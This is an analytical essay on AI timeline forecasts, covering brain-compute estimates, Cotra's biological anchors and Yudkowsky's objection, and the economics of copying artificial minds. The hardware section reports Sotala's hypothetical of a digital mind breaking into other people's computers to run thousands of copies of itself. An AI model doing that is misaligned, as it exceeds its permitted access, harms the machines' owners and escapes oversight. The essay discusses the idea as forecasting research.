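| Emulation, electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | $1 billion | $1.7 million |
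| Emulation, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | $1.7 billion |

The last column understates the full price because it covers only the chips, not the rest of the computer or the electricity. Chips also rarely reach their rated speed in practice, and some of the improvement since 2015 comes from calculating with less precise numbers. Even if the true prices were ten times higher, they would still be below $20 an hour for every estimate up to 10¹⁶.

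Grace expected prices to keep falling tenfold every four years, so that hardware for the spiking-neuron emulation would compete with a $100-an-hour human in 2027. That forecast now looks close to right. It would have seemed too optimistic two years after her post, when AI Impacts found that prices were falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. AI chips have improved faster than that. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100. If the GB300 counts as a 2025 chip, that is a rate of tenfold in just under six years.

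In 2017, AI Impacts also estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed and a further 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040. It defined such hardware as a machine that performs as many computations as a brain for no more than the cost of a person, which it took to be about $100 an hour. The upper end of its range for the required performance was 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second per dollar. The best current chip exceeds that if only the chip's price is counted, though including the rest of the computer might bring its performance per dollar back within the range. Human-level hardware by this definition has probably arrived, unless the brain needs far more computing than these estimates allow.

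### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Bostrom's evidence that early AI failed for lack of hardware came largely from Moravec. According to Moravec, computers became a hundred thousand times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs barely rose above 1 MIPS. AI groups had less money to spend on each machine, and as prices fell, they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. In the 1960s their machines cost a few million dollars. By the early 1980s many used $100,000 minicomputers, and by the mid-1980s $10,000 workstations that were no faster. In 1990 a $1,000 personal computer provided the same 1 MIPS. The power available then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

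Carlsmith's range for the brain starts at 10¹³ FLOP per second, about ten million times what those early machines could do. Cleverer programming seems unlikely to have made up the difference, so Bostrom and Moravec were probably right that human-level AI was out of reach. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders and Moravec's adviser, disagreed at the time. He thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, joking that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

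It is harder to show that hardware also set the pace of AI's more modest progress. Moravec's best example is chess. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity. Between 1956 and 1997, chess programs rose from very weak play to world-champion level, and the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold.

The economist Robin Hanson was not convinced. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he points out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought these fields needed more computing power than they had. They worked instead on problems they believed were limited by how much their programs knew. If they were right, progress in chess is little evidence of what was holding up the rest of AI. Moravec answered that AI's founders had been wrong to think they could reproduce intelligence by copying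 conscious reasoning. He thought most intelligence was unconscious and required both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". By including the second requirement, he conceded part of Hanson's point, since a faster processor doesn't supply the knowledge.

Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the whole budget have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error by then. He still held that computing power was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, but accepted that a sudden glut of it would expose other bottlenecks.

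Grace suggested testing the stronger claim, that hardware was nearly all that mattered, by seeing whether the world passes human-level hardware uneventfully. In October 2005, after Blue Gene/L had passed the low estimate, Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He still saw no major breakthrough in March 2008. Ten years later Summit passed the high estimate, and human-level AI still did not arrive.

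The test was not entirely fair, because the record-holding machines mostly belonged to government laboratories that had other uses for them. With the ten years Bostrom allowed, AI laboratories might not have had 10¹⁷ ops until 2028, but companies reached that speed sooner. Microsoft's cloud division now has a machine that runs at 5.6 × 10¹⁷ on Linpack and ranks seventh in the world. Bostrom's hardware dates were roughly right, but human-level AI did not arrive when the hardware did.

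## The software problem and forecasts from training compute

Bostrom thought the missing software could come from learning the brain's principles or from scanning a particular brain. He gave a date only for the first. In his 1998 paper, he offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

He meant that by then they would know the brain's basic principles well enough to implement them on a computer, not that they would understand the whole brain. He admitted that the guess might be too optimistic, but defended it by pointing out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, in 1982.

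### How much of the brain is built in

The first route requires knowing the brain's learning rules and the structure a newborn brain starts with. Bostrom thought there were few rules, perhaps two or three, and that researchers were close to knowing them. He was more worried about the starting structure, because if every human ability depended on its own inherited wiring, researchers would have to work out each piece separately, and that could take a very long time.

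He gave several reasons to think that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device:

- Experimenters had rerouted visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's cortex that normally handles sound, and it became sensitive to visual features.
- People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch.
- The cortex has much the same layers and circuits everywhere, and even in different species.
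- Humans outgrew their ape-like ancestors quickly by evolutionary standards, which left little time to build in much specialised knowledge.

Other parts of the brain are less flexible. People who lose the hippocampus can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over. Whales and dolphins are also a problem for the argument, since they have bigger cortices than humans but no comparable language or abstract thought. Bostrom replied, without direct evidence, that the difference might be due to a few simple parameters, or even to dolphins lacking a drive to learn about abstract relationships.

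The scanning route avoids these questions. In the 2000 article, Bostrom describes a proposal to have tiny machines take apart a frozen brain and record the position of every neuron and synapse. To simulate the brain, researchers would need to know how each type of neuron behaves but not how thinking works. They would also need scanning technology that did not exist at the time.

### Would the software collapse under its own bugs?

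Jerry Ravetz, another of the commentators in *Futures*, doubted that faster computers would lead to smarter programs. In Bostrom's summary of the objection, programs on faster machines grow larger and have more bugs, until this cancels the gain in speed. Ravetz thought that anyone who followed the news about failing IT systems would soon lose their fantasies about ever smarter machines.

Bostrom answered that this applied at most to classical AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. Such programs tend to fail completely when one thing goes wrong. Brains work reliably even though their parts are unreliable and somewhat haphazardly arranged, so a program modelled on the brain could also tolerate errors.

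Experience supports Bostrom's view here. The program that trains a large neural network is small compared with the network, and nobody writes the network's billions of weights by hand. A slightly wrong weight rarely matters. But Ravetz was right to expect trouble with reliability, which has come back in a different form. When a language model makes something up, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

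### The method Bostrom set aside

*Backpropagation*, the learning rule behind today's AI, was already well known in 1998. It compares a network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. He also saw no way to supply the right answer for every output neuron outside a few well-defined tasks. He had more hope for rules closer to biology, such as Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

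In 2012, the year of his guess, a network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It had about 650,000 neurons, and its designers trained it with backpropagation. Researchers later overcame the shortage of right answers by training language models to predict the next word of existing text, which already contains the answer.

Bostrom was right that the computation needed to train a neural network grows faster than the network itself, because a larger network needs both more examples and more computation for each one. He thought this would rule the method out, but companies turned out to be willing to pay for the computation.

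Bostrom's broader prediction held up much better than his choice of learning rule. He expected a system to develop its abilities mostly from a few general rules and a great deal of experience, with little knowledge built in by hand. This fairly describes current models, in which much the same network design learns text, images and sound. Neuroscience deserves some of the credit, since artificial neurons began as a rough imitation of real ones, but researchers did not build these models by discovering how the cortex learns and copying it. Bostrom had allowed for this in 2000, when he wrote that there might be faster routes nobody had yet thought of.

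Brain emulation has moved much more slowly. The Blue Brain project hoped in 2005 to finish a small column of cortex within two or three years and later to simulate an entire brain, which it never did. By 2024 biologists had mapped the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many. A map of connections also leaves out much that an emulation needs, including how strong each synapse is and how it changes with experience. By 2026 nobody had emulated the whole brain of any mammal.

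### The computing it takes to train a mind

The early argument estimated only the computing needed to run a mind, in operations *per second*, and not the total needed to train one.

It did contain a hidden assumption about that total. If a machine has to grow up like a child and learns as efficiently as one, training it means running it for about twenty years, or 6 × 10⁸ seconds. That takes 6 × 10²² operations at Bostrom's low estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 6 × 10²⁵ at his high estimate of 10¹⁷.

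Developers have since exceeded that entire range. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and its GPT-4.5 probably took more than 10²⁶ in early 2025. Neither was human-level AI. Either machines need more training than a child does, or the brain does more computing than Bostrom thought. The 20-year upbringing also covers only a successful attempt, and researchers would presumably have had to make many failed attempts first.

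### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to supply the missing term in a report for Open Philanthropy, which she announced in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) with a warning that its numbers were "very much in flux". She asked in what year a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning a single model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her milestone is defined by impact, unlike the others, though a model that could do all human intellectual work would very likely qualify.

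She had reasons to concentrate on computing. Epoch AI, in a 2022 guide to the report, notes that many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old and began to outperform others only once researchers had enough computing power. Training compute is also much easier to measure than the quality of ideas.

She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then how soon somebody could pay for it.

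For the first half, she used the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing it had taken to "train" one. There is no single answer, so she worked out several, which she called *biological anchors*, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

**Lifetime.** A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand to allow for what evolution has already built into a newborn's brain. She still thought the result was too low, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. It also implied that the largest training runs of the time had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI, but they hadn't produced it. She settled on a median of 10²⁸ FLOP.

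**Evolution.** Evolution can be seen as an enormous search that found the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. Her median estimate of the total computation was 10⁴¹ FLOP. Spread over the roughly seven hundred million years since the first neurons, that is about 5,000 FLOP per second for each animal, which is reasonable for a worm with a few hundred neurons.

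Cotra gave most of the weight to three neural network anchors, which are based on how machine learning works. She assumed that a transformative model would use about as much computing as a brain for each *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, a subjective second is three or four words. The model's size determines how many training examples it needs. The length of each example depends on the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Guessing the next word needs only a few seconds' worth of data, while learning to run a company might need months' worth, because the results of a decision take that long to appear.

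**Genome.** The last anchor assumes a model with a brain's computing power but only as many adjustable numbers as there are bytes in the human genome, which is under a billion. It also assumes a very long horizon, because testing a set of genes takes an animal's lifetime. Cotra's median estimate of the training compute was 10³³ FLOP.

In the medium-horizon anchor, for example, horizons run from 10³ to 10⁶ subjective seconds, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 3 × 10⁴, or nine hours. If the model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, one training example takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP therefore corresponds to about 10¹⁴ examples, which would take a person a hundred billion years to live through.

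### From a quantity to a date

Cotra then estimated how fast three things would change:

1. *Algorithmic progress*, the discovery of methods that need less computing for the same result. She assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.
2. The price of computing. She expected it to halve every two and a half years and to level off after falling a millionfold.
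3. Willingness to spend. After a surge up to 2025, she expected the budget for the largest training run to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Forecasters combine these factors into *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Cotra's three doubling times together imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

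A rough version of her forecast takes only a short calculation. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor required 3 × 10¹¹ times as much. At 2.5-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes 29 years, until 2049. This ignores the surge before 2025, which would make the date earlier, and the limits on spending and algorithms, which would make it later. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for the other anchors.

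| Anchor | Weight | Median training compute (FLOP) | Year reached at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2033 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 2043 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2045 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2055 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2065 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Her full model used a range of values around each median and put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the early probabilities were somewhat too high because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle might intervene. She thought the late ones were too low because researchers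 would probably have found other methods by then.

In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), guesses that her timeline has since shortened further.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, attacked the report in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The essay set off the long exchange that Alexander covered in *Biological Anchors*. Moravec had used the same method decades earlier. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computer programs use computing in such different ways that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating the other. In his view, how much computing an AI needs depends on how well its builders understand the problem. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but people could by 1920 because of what they had learned in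 between.

He also argued that if existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, the many people working on AI would probably find better ones before then. He therefore expected it earlier than Cotra did, whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something else replaced it.

He was also suspicious of the date. Cotra's model, written in 2020, gave 2052, which fits a generalisation he credited to Charles Platt, that people always predict strong AI is about thirty years away.

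The coincidence with Platt's law proves little, because a forecaster with good reasons may also arrive at thirty years. The other two arguments are stronger, and the report's defenders partly accepted them. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force approach and treats the date for it as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI, since methods that need less compute could only bring that date forward. But if 2050 is an upper bound, transformative AI will probably arrive earlier, as Yudkowsky argued, and the median forecast should be some way before 2050.

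A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* replied differently, arguing that Cotra's framework assumes very little. People who think the real obstacle is data can raise the training requirement and slow its decline, and the rest of the calculation still works. The commenter compared the framework to a climate model, but climate models rest on tested physics, and nobody could test the anchors. A framework that works with any training requirement can give almost any date, so its forecast depends on the estimates that Yudkowsky said nobody was in a position to make.

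So far no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect a date before 2050, but credits this to the quick success of deep learning. The nearest thing to a new paradigm came in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which uses much more computing at inference. Alexander considers this too small a change to count. Some of his critics reply that it is exactly the sort of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. The reasoning models are still large networks that learn by backpropagation, so "paradigm shift" seems too strong, but Cotra's calculation did not account for extended reasoning.

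### Which inputs were wrong

By 2025 there were five years of data to compare with the forecast. Alexander relies on a review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements to check a successor to Cotra's model that Tom Davidson published through Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research and estimated that a system able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do 20% of them. Alexander says Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

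Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold, which presumably includes the early surge in spending. They had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had not accounted for companies running each training job for longer.

Cotra's biggest mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became 200% more efficient. This accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the threefold gap between the forecast and what happened, and everything else accounts for a factor of 1.3.

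Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition programs. They retrained leading models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, and found that the computing needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra suspected this was too fast to apply to transformative AI, so she used a slower rate. Researchers in image recognition could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test, while a transformative model might have to improve at vision, language and movement separately.

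Cotra's adjustment went the wrong way, but her estimate would have been too low even without it, since halving every 16 months is a gain of 68% a year, far below 200%. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that efficiency improves much faster at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged that this part was weak, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main components.

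Using 10.7-fold growth instead of 2.5-fold in the envelope calculation moves the medium-horizon anchor's date from 2049 to 2031, and even the evolution anchor's date becomes 2037. The later dates assume that spending can keep growing at its recent pace, which is doubtful. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gave 2030.

Alexander remarks that this "matches the current vibes". That agreement only weakly supports the corrected model, because people in 2026 have seen the same data. The model has not yet predicted anything that forecasters didn't know when they corrected it. Sarma and colleagues find that models of this kind now centre on the 2030s, but also complain that the influential ones have not been independently validated.

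The most important input, how fast the computing needed for a given result falls, is still uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, which imply that this requirement halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI thinks it falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and calls "algorithmic progress" a slightly misleading name because some of the gain comes from better data. At tenfold a year, with the same growth in hardware, the medium-horizon anchor would arrive in 2027, four years earlier than under the slower estimate.

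Some critics had seen the weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained in 2022 that the model, though elaborate, rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and that its forecast of algorithmic progress depended on a single paper. Alexander thinks the first criticism was wrong but the second was right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. This made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

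### What happened to the anchors

The anchors are harder to score, since nobody will know how much training was enough until someone has trained a transformative model. Alexander argues that they mattered little, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days would barely change the result. But even if the bad estimates at the extremes cancel, that doesn't make the middle one, which Yudkowsky objected to, any better. Alexander is unsure whether the method worked or Cotra was lucky.

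Alexander also thinks that experience has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. He seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". Cotra means the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, while Alexander means how long a task takes a person. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, yet they can finish jobs that take a person hours. If anything, this suggests that training on short examples is more effective than Cotra feared, which would favour the anchors that require less compute.

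Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" model keeps Cotra's method of projecting spending, prices and algorithms, but it estimates the training requirement from *scaling laws* instead of from the brain. Scaling laws are the measured relation between a model's training compute and how well it predicts its data. Using them answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since the estimate is based on the kind of machines that companies are building. A forecaster still has to decide how well a model must predict its data to count as transformative.

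Training runs have reached only the lowest of Cotra's anchors, the lifetime anchor, and only if we count better algorithms. GPT-4.5 used a little over 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundredth of that anchor. But the anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, and threefold improvement each year makes algorithms about 240 times more efficient after five years. The effective compute of the largest runs of early 2025 was therefore roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, just past the lifetime anchor and about four thousand times below the short-horizon one. If growth has continued at the same rate, the largest runs of 2026 are still a few hundred times below the short-horizon anchor.

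No model in 2025 had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a weight of only 5%. Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a few months after GPT-4.5, was more capable but probably took less compute to train.

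## The argument that an artificial mind can be copied at almost no cost

A developer pays to train each model only once, however expensive training becomes. Bostrom wrote in 2000 that once somebody has built the first artificial intelligence, "the marginal cost of creating an additional artificial intelligence" is "close to zero," apart from the hardware it requires. His reason is that an artificial intelligence is software, which anyone can copy. He concluded that artificial minds could soon exist in great numbers.

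Bostrom claims that duplicating an artificial mind costs almost nothing, but this claim does not cover the cost of running the duplicate. A copied file does nothing until a computer runs it, and two copies working at the same time need twice the computing power of one.

Later versions of the argument often drop the qualification. In his reply to critics, Bostrom himself mentions only the "very low cost" of copying AI programs. The economist Robin Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single brain emulation as a lawyer and then "make a billion copies". Running those copies would take a billion times as much computing as running one. The website for Hanson's *The Age of Em* suggests training an emulation for a job and copying it a million times, though it adds that emulations will displace most workers only when they are cheap to make. *Racing Toward The Spike* is more careful, and expects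 storage and running time to be far cheaper by then but "still not entirely free".

### Spreading the cost of the first copy

Suppose making the first artificial worker costs F and running one for a year costs c. Running n copies for a year then costs F + nc in total, or F/n + c per copy. In the table, F is assumed to be $10 billion and c to be $50,000.

| Copies (n) | Share of F per copy | Running cost per copy | Total per copy |
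|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $50,000 | about $10 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | $10.05 million |
| 200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 100 million | $100 | $50,000 | $50,100 |

The two costs are equal when n is F/c, here 200,000 copies. When n is much larger, almost all of the cost per copy is the running cost, c. With 100 million copies, eliminating the training cost would save $100 per copy, while halving the running cost would save $25,000 per copy.

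A copy is worth running only if its work earns more than its running cost, c. If each copy does $80,000 worth of work a year, it contributes $30,000 towards F, and the developer breaks even in a year with about 333,000 copies. If c were $90,000, each copy would lose $10,000 a year, and running more copies would increase the loss even if F were zero.

Somebody has to pay the equivalent of F for every human worker. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Over a forty-year career, that is about $6,000 per working year, not counting later training, so copying saves a fairly modest amount of money. The saving in time is much larger. A person needs two or even three decades to become productive, as Sotala points out, while a copy can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it.

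### Copying a skill and copying a person

Bostrom had already cited copying in 1998 as a reason to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. He wrote that if one AI became outstanding in some field, later ones could load its program or "synaptic weight-matrix" (now usually called its weights) and immediately perform as well without repeating the training. He thought this made the intellectual achievements of AIs "additive" in a way that human achievements mostly are not.

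Combining skills from different minds is harder than copying a whole mind. Copying an AI chemist and an AI lawyer produces two more specialists, not one machine good at both jobs. Bostrom acknowledges that combining the best parts of several AIs would depend on the extent to which they were built from standard modules. Sotala sets the same condition, and imagines an extreme case in which a population of minds keeps nearly all its skills in a few shared modules and each mind learns very little for itself.

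The economics of copying whole minds goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994). Hanson thought designing an intelligence from scratch might be so hard that *uploads*, or brain emulations, would arrive first, because people could build them without understanding how they work. A copied upload would know everything the original knew, so it would need no upbringing or professional training. Hanson concluded that uploads could multiply as fast as factories could make their artificial brains and bodies, provided someone paid for them.

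His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she might agree as long as the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. She might even agree if the copy had to repay the price of its own hardware, provided its wages would cover the repayments and leave enough to live on. By the same reasoning, she should keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept.

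Even a small number of such lawyers can change the whole profession, as long as there are enough of them that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. Wages for contract lawyers should then fall close to the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers should be copies of the person who accepts it. Even if most uploads found such a life intolerable and refused to copy themselves, their wages would still fall.

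Hanson thought several things could slow this down. Many copies of one mind would think alike, which would be a handicap in creative trades, though standardised lawyers might find it easier to build a reputation. People learn most of a job by working alongside colleagues, so employers could take on newcomers only gradually. Uploads would also have to guard against theft, since a thief who stole one copy could make millions more and force them to work.

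He also noted that someone has to recover the cost of training. He expected uploads to sell their work for well above its marginal cost, as software companies do, and thought some families might limit their own numbers to keep prices up. This is in tension with the prediction that wages will collapse. If competition pushes the price of a copy's work down to its marginal cost, c, nothing is left to pay for training, F, and investors will hesitate to fund the next worker. Wages should fall that far only where rival families offer the same skill and have already paid for their training. The owner of the only good artificial lawyer could charge nearly as much as a human lawyer does.

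Hanson still expected total wealth to rise. People who owned shares in the firms that lent money to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer, while people with only their labour to sell would lose. He advised readers to diversify their assets and thought governments would do better to tax uploads and compensate the losers than to ban copying.

### Wages that follow the price of computers

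A few years later, around 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, turned the idea into a growth model. The simplest version is one equation:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents determine how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine intelligences, so a machine intelligence can replace a person directly, whereas ordinary computers make people more productive.

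An investor who buys a computer has to earn the interest on the money plus the value the computer loses. Suppose the machine needed to do one person's work costs $100,000, interest is 10% and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The investor then has to earn about $45,000 a year from the machine.

While human workers cost less than machine workers, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise along with output per person. As computers get cheaper, the two costs eventually become equal. Investors then build as many machine workers as are profitable, which keeps wages equal to what a machine worker must earn to cover its cost. From then on, wages fall with the price of computers, halving every two years.

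With parameters that Hanson calls conservative, the economy grows 4.3% a year before this point and 45% a year after it, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. This result depends on computer prices continuing to fall at the same rate. Hanson also assumes that investors can produce machine intelligences instantly and pay only for the computers, so F is in effect zero. He reports that the conclusions still hold when he counts software separately.

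Wages would not fall if people wanted some services only from other people. Hanson suggests, for example, that having a human servant may confer status. If such work kept human labour's exponent at 0.05, down from 0.25, wages would rise with output again, and output would double every 27 months.

In another version of the model, machines take over a range of jobs one by one. Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. He assumes that output per person grows by 22% a year during the change, about eight times as fast as before, so much of the speed of the takeover comes from this assumed boom.

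Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result about wages. He finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, a worker's wage converges to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce that work, which is what that computing could earn in its best other use. He also finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

But Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages will be higher than before AGI if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Hanson's model ties the wage to the price of a computer, which keeps falling, whereas Restrepo ties it to what computing can earn, which may stay high if there is enough valuable work for it. The running cost c therefore includes the value of whatever else the computers could have done, as well as chips and electricity. A company that runs an artificial bookkeeper,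 for example, gives up the chance to use those computers for research on fusion energy.

### Where the hardware comes from

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom repeats the claim that, "hardware aside," an artificial mind can be copied at almost no cost, and he extends it to uploads. He adds that it might be more efficient to concentrate the available computing power in one very powerful mind than to divide it among many. In that case there could be few artificial minds even if copying were free and hardware plentiful.

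In his 2012 list of the advantages of digital minds, Sotala treats hardware as the main limit on their numbers, much as food and medicine limit human populations. He considers two ways a mind could get more hardware, which are to earn money and buy it or to break into other people's computers. For the second, he assumes that a mind could take over as many computers as the best criminals of the time, and that personal computers will be a hundred times as powerful as in 2012. On these assumptions, a mind that needs 10¹³ FLOP per second could run 12,000 copies of itself.

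That number is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computing power used to calculate it. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same stolen computers would run 120 copies. At Bostrom's high figure of 10¹⁷ they would run one, though the software is equally easy to copy whichever estimate is used.

The number of early copies also depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle to human-level AI. If it is hardware, the first such AI may need the best machine in the world, leaving no capacity for a second. If it is software, there may already be enough computers to run a great many copies when someone finds the right program. Sotala calls this a *hardware overhang*. Hanson made a similar point in 1994, when he warned that delaying uploads would make their arrival more sudden because computers would keep improving in the meantime.

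In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) add that the stock of hardware can grow. Manufacturers will build more as long as the value of its output covers the cost of making it. Even if people could afford only a few digital minds at first, the number could grow exponentially until something else, such as natural resources, ran short. Shulman and Bostrom think this could push wages down towards "machine subsistence levels", which might be too low to keep a human alive.

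Shulman and Bostrom are mainly interested in what people would owe to such minds. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, they argue, there would be a strong case for giving scarce energy to the digital minds. They also expect owners to delete old minds often and run the newest version on the same hardware. They don't discuss how this affects F, but it changes the calculation because each new version has its own development cost. A developer who replaces a model every few months has only those months to recover that cost.

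### Whether copies would co-operate

Large groups often fail to achieve shared goals because each member benefits whether or not they contribute. Sotala thinks copies of one mind could avoid this problem if their designers gave them the same goals and no self-interest. An upload might accept deletion as long as other copies survived. Following earlier work by Shulman, he also describes how copying could improve the workers. An upload could try thousands of changes on different copies and keep only the best, or save a copy of itself while rested and run that one whenever the current one became tired.

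Uploads are human minds, however, and Sotala allows that they might co-operate no better than people do now. Copying could then leave each of them poor without making them powerful as a group. Hanson expected some families of copies to be loyal and others to fight constantly, and thought a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different. Copies with the same desires won't necessarily co-operate, since two of them may want the same job.

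### Fuller's objection

The sociologist Steve Fuller, who also commented on Bostrom's article in *Futures*, accepted that machines might outsmart humans within fifty years but doubted that this would matter as much as Bostrom thought. Bostrom quotes him as arguing that the course of history depends on knowledge available to "a critical mass of reasonably well-resourced people", and that futurologists pay too much attention to elites. Fuller would have taken Bostrom more seriously if Bostrom had given reasons to think that ordinary middle-class people around the world could get superhuman computers.

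Bostrom mentions in his reply that an artificial mind could be copied at almost no cost, but he admits that he doesn't know how long it would take for a critical mass of people to have their own AIs. He argues that the consequences could be large even if only a few people had them, because the first AIs could make inventions that affect everyone.

His example is the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that could quickly and cheaply build a wide range of products, including more assemblers. The first AIs might design assemblers, which would then make computers to run more AIs.

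This answer removes the hardware limit by assuming a technology that nobody had then or has now. It also requires the first few AIs to be good enough engineers to invent it. Without assemblers, the extra computers would have to come from ordinary chip factories, and Bostrom had noted in 1998 that a modern one could cost over $2 billion.

The rest of his reply doesn't depend on assemblers. A technology can change history while very few people control it, as nuclear weapons did. Fuller's demand for wide availability also looks easier to meet now than it did then, because companies rent out AI models over the internet and customers don't need powerful computers of their own. But the company that owns a model's weights still decides who may run it and at what price, so Fuller was right that cheap copying does not by itself put a technology in ordinary people's hands.

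### Four premises

Bostrom's conclusion that artificial minds could soon be numerous, and that their numbers would amplify the original breakthrough, depends on four premises:

1. Someone can duplicate what the system has learned, so a copy needs no training of its own.
2. There is enough hardware to run the copies.
3. Running a copy costs less than its work is worth.
4. Many copies together get more done than a few.

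Only the premise about duplication follows from an artificial mind being software. The other three premises concern factories, prices and how work is organised, and any of them could be false even if copying is perfect and free.

The premise about hardware is separate from the premise about cost, because the world could have plenty of computers and still none on which another copy would earn more than it costs to run. In an online discussion in July 2000, Hanson (2000) assumed that running an upload would become cheaper than paying a human while human labour was still highly valued. Robert Bradbury replied that hardware would take a while to become that cheap, and that by then uploads would have to compete with people whose abilities technology had improved. As copies multiply, they also compete for the same chips, which may raise the running cost, and for the same customers, which lowers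 what each copy can charge.

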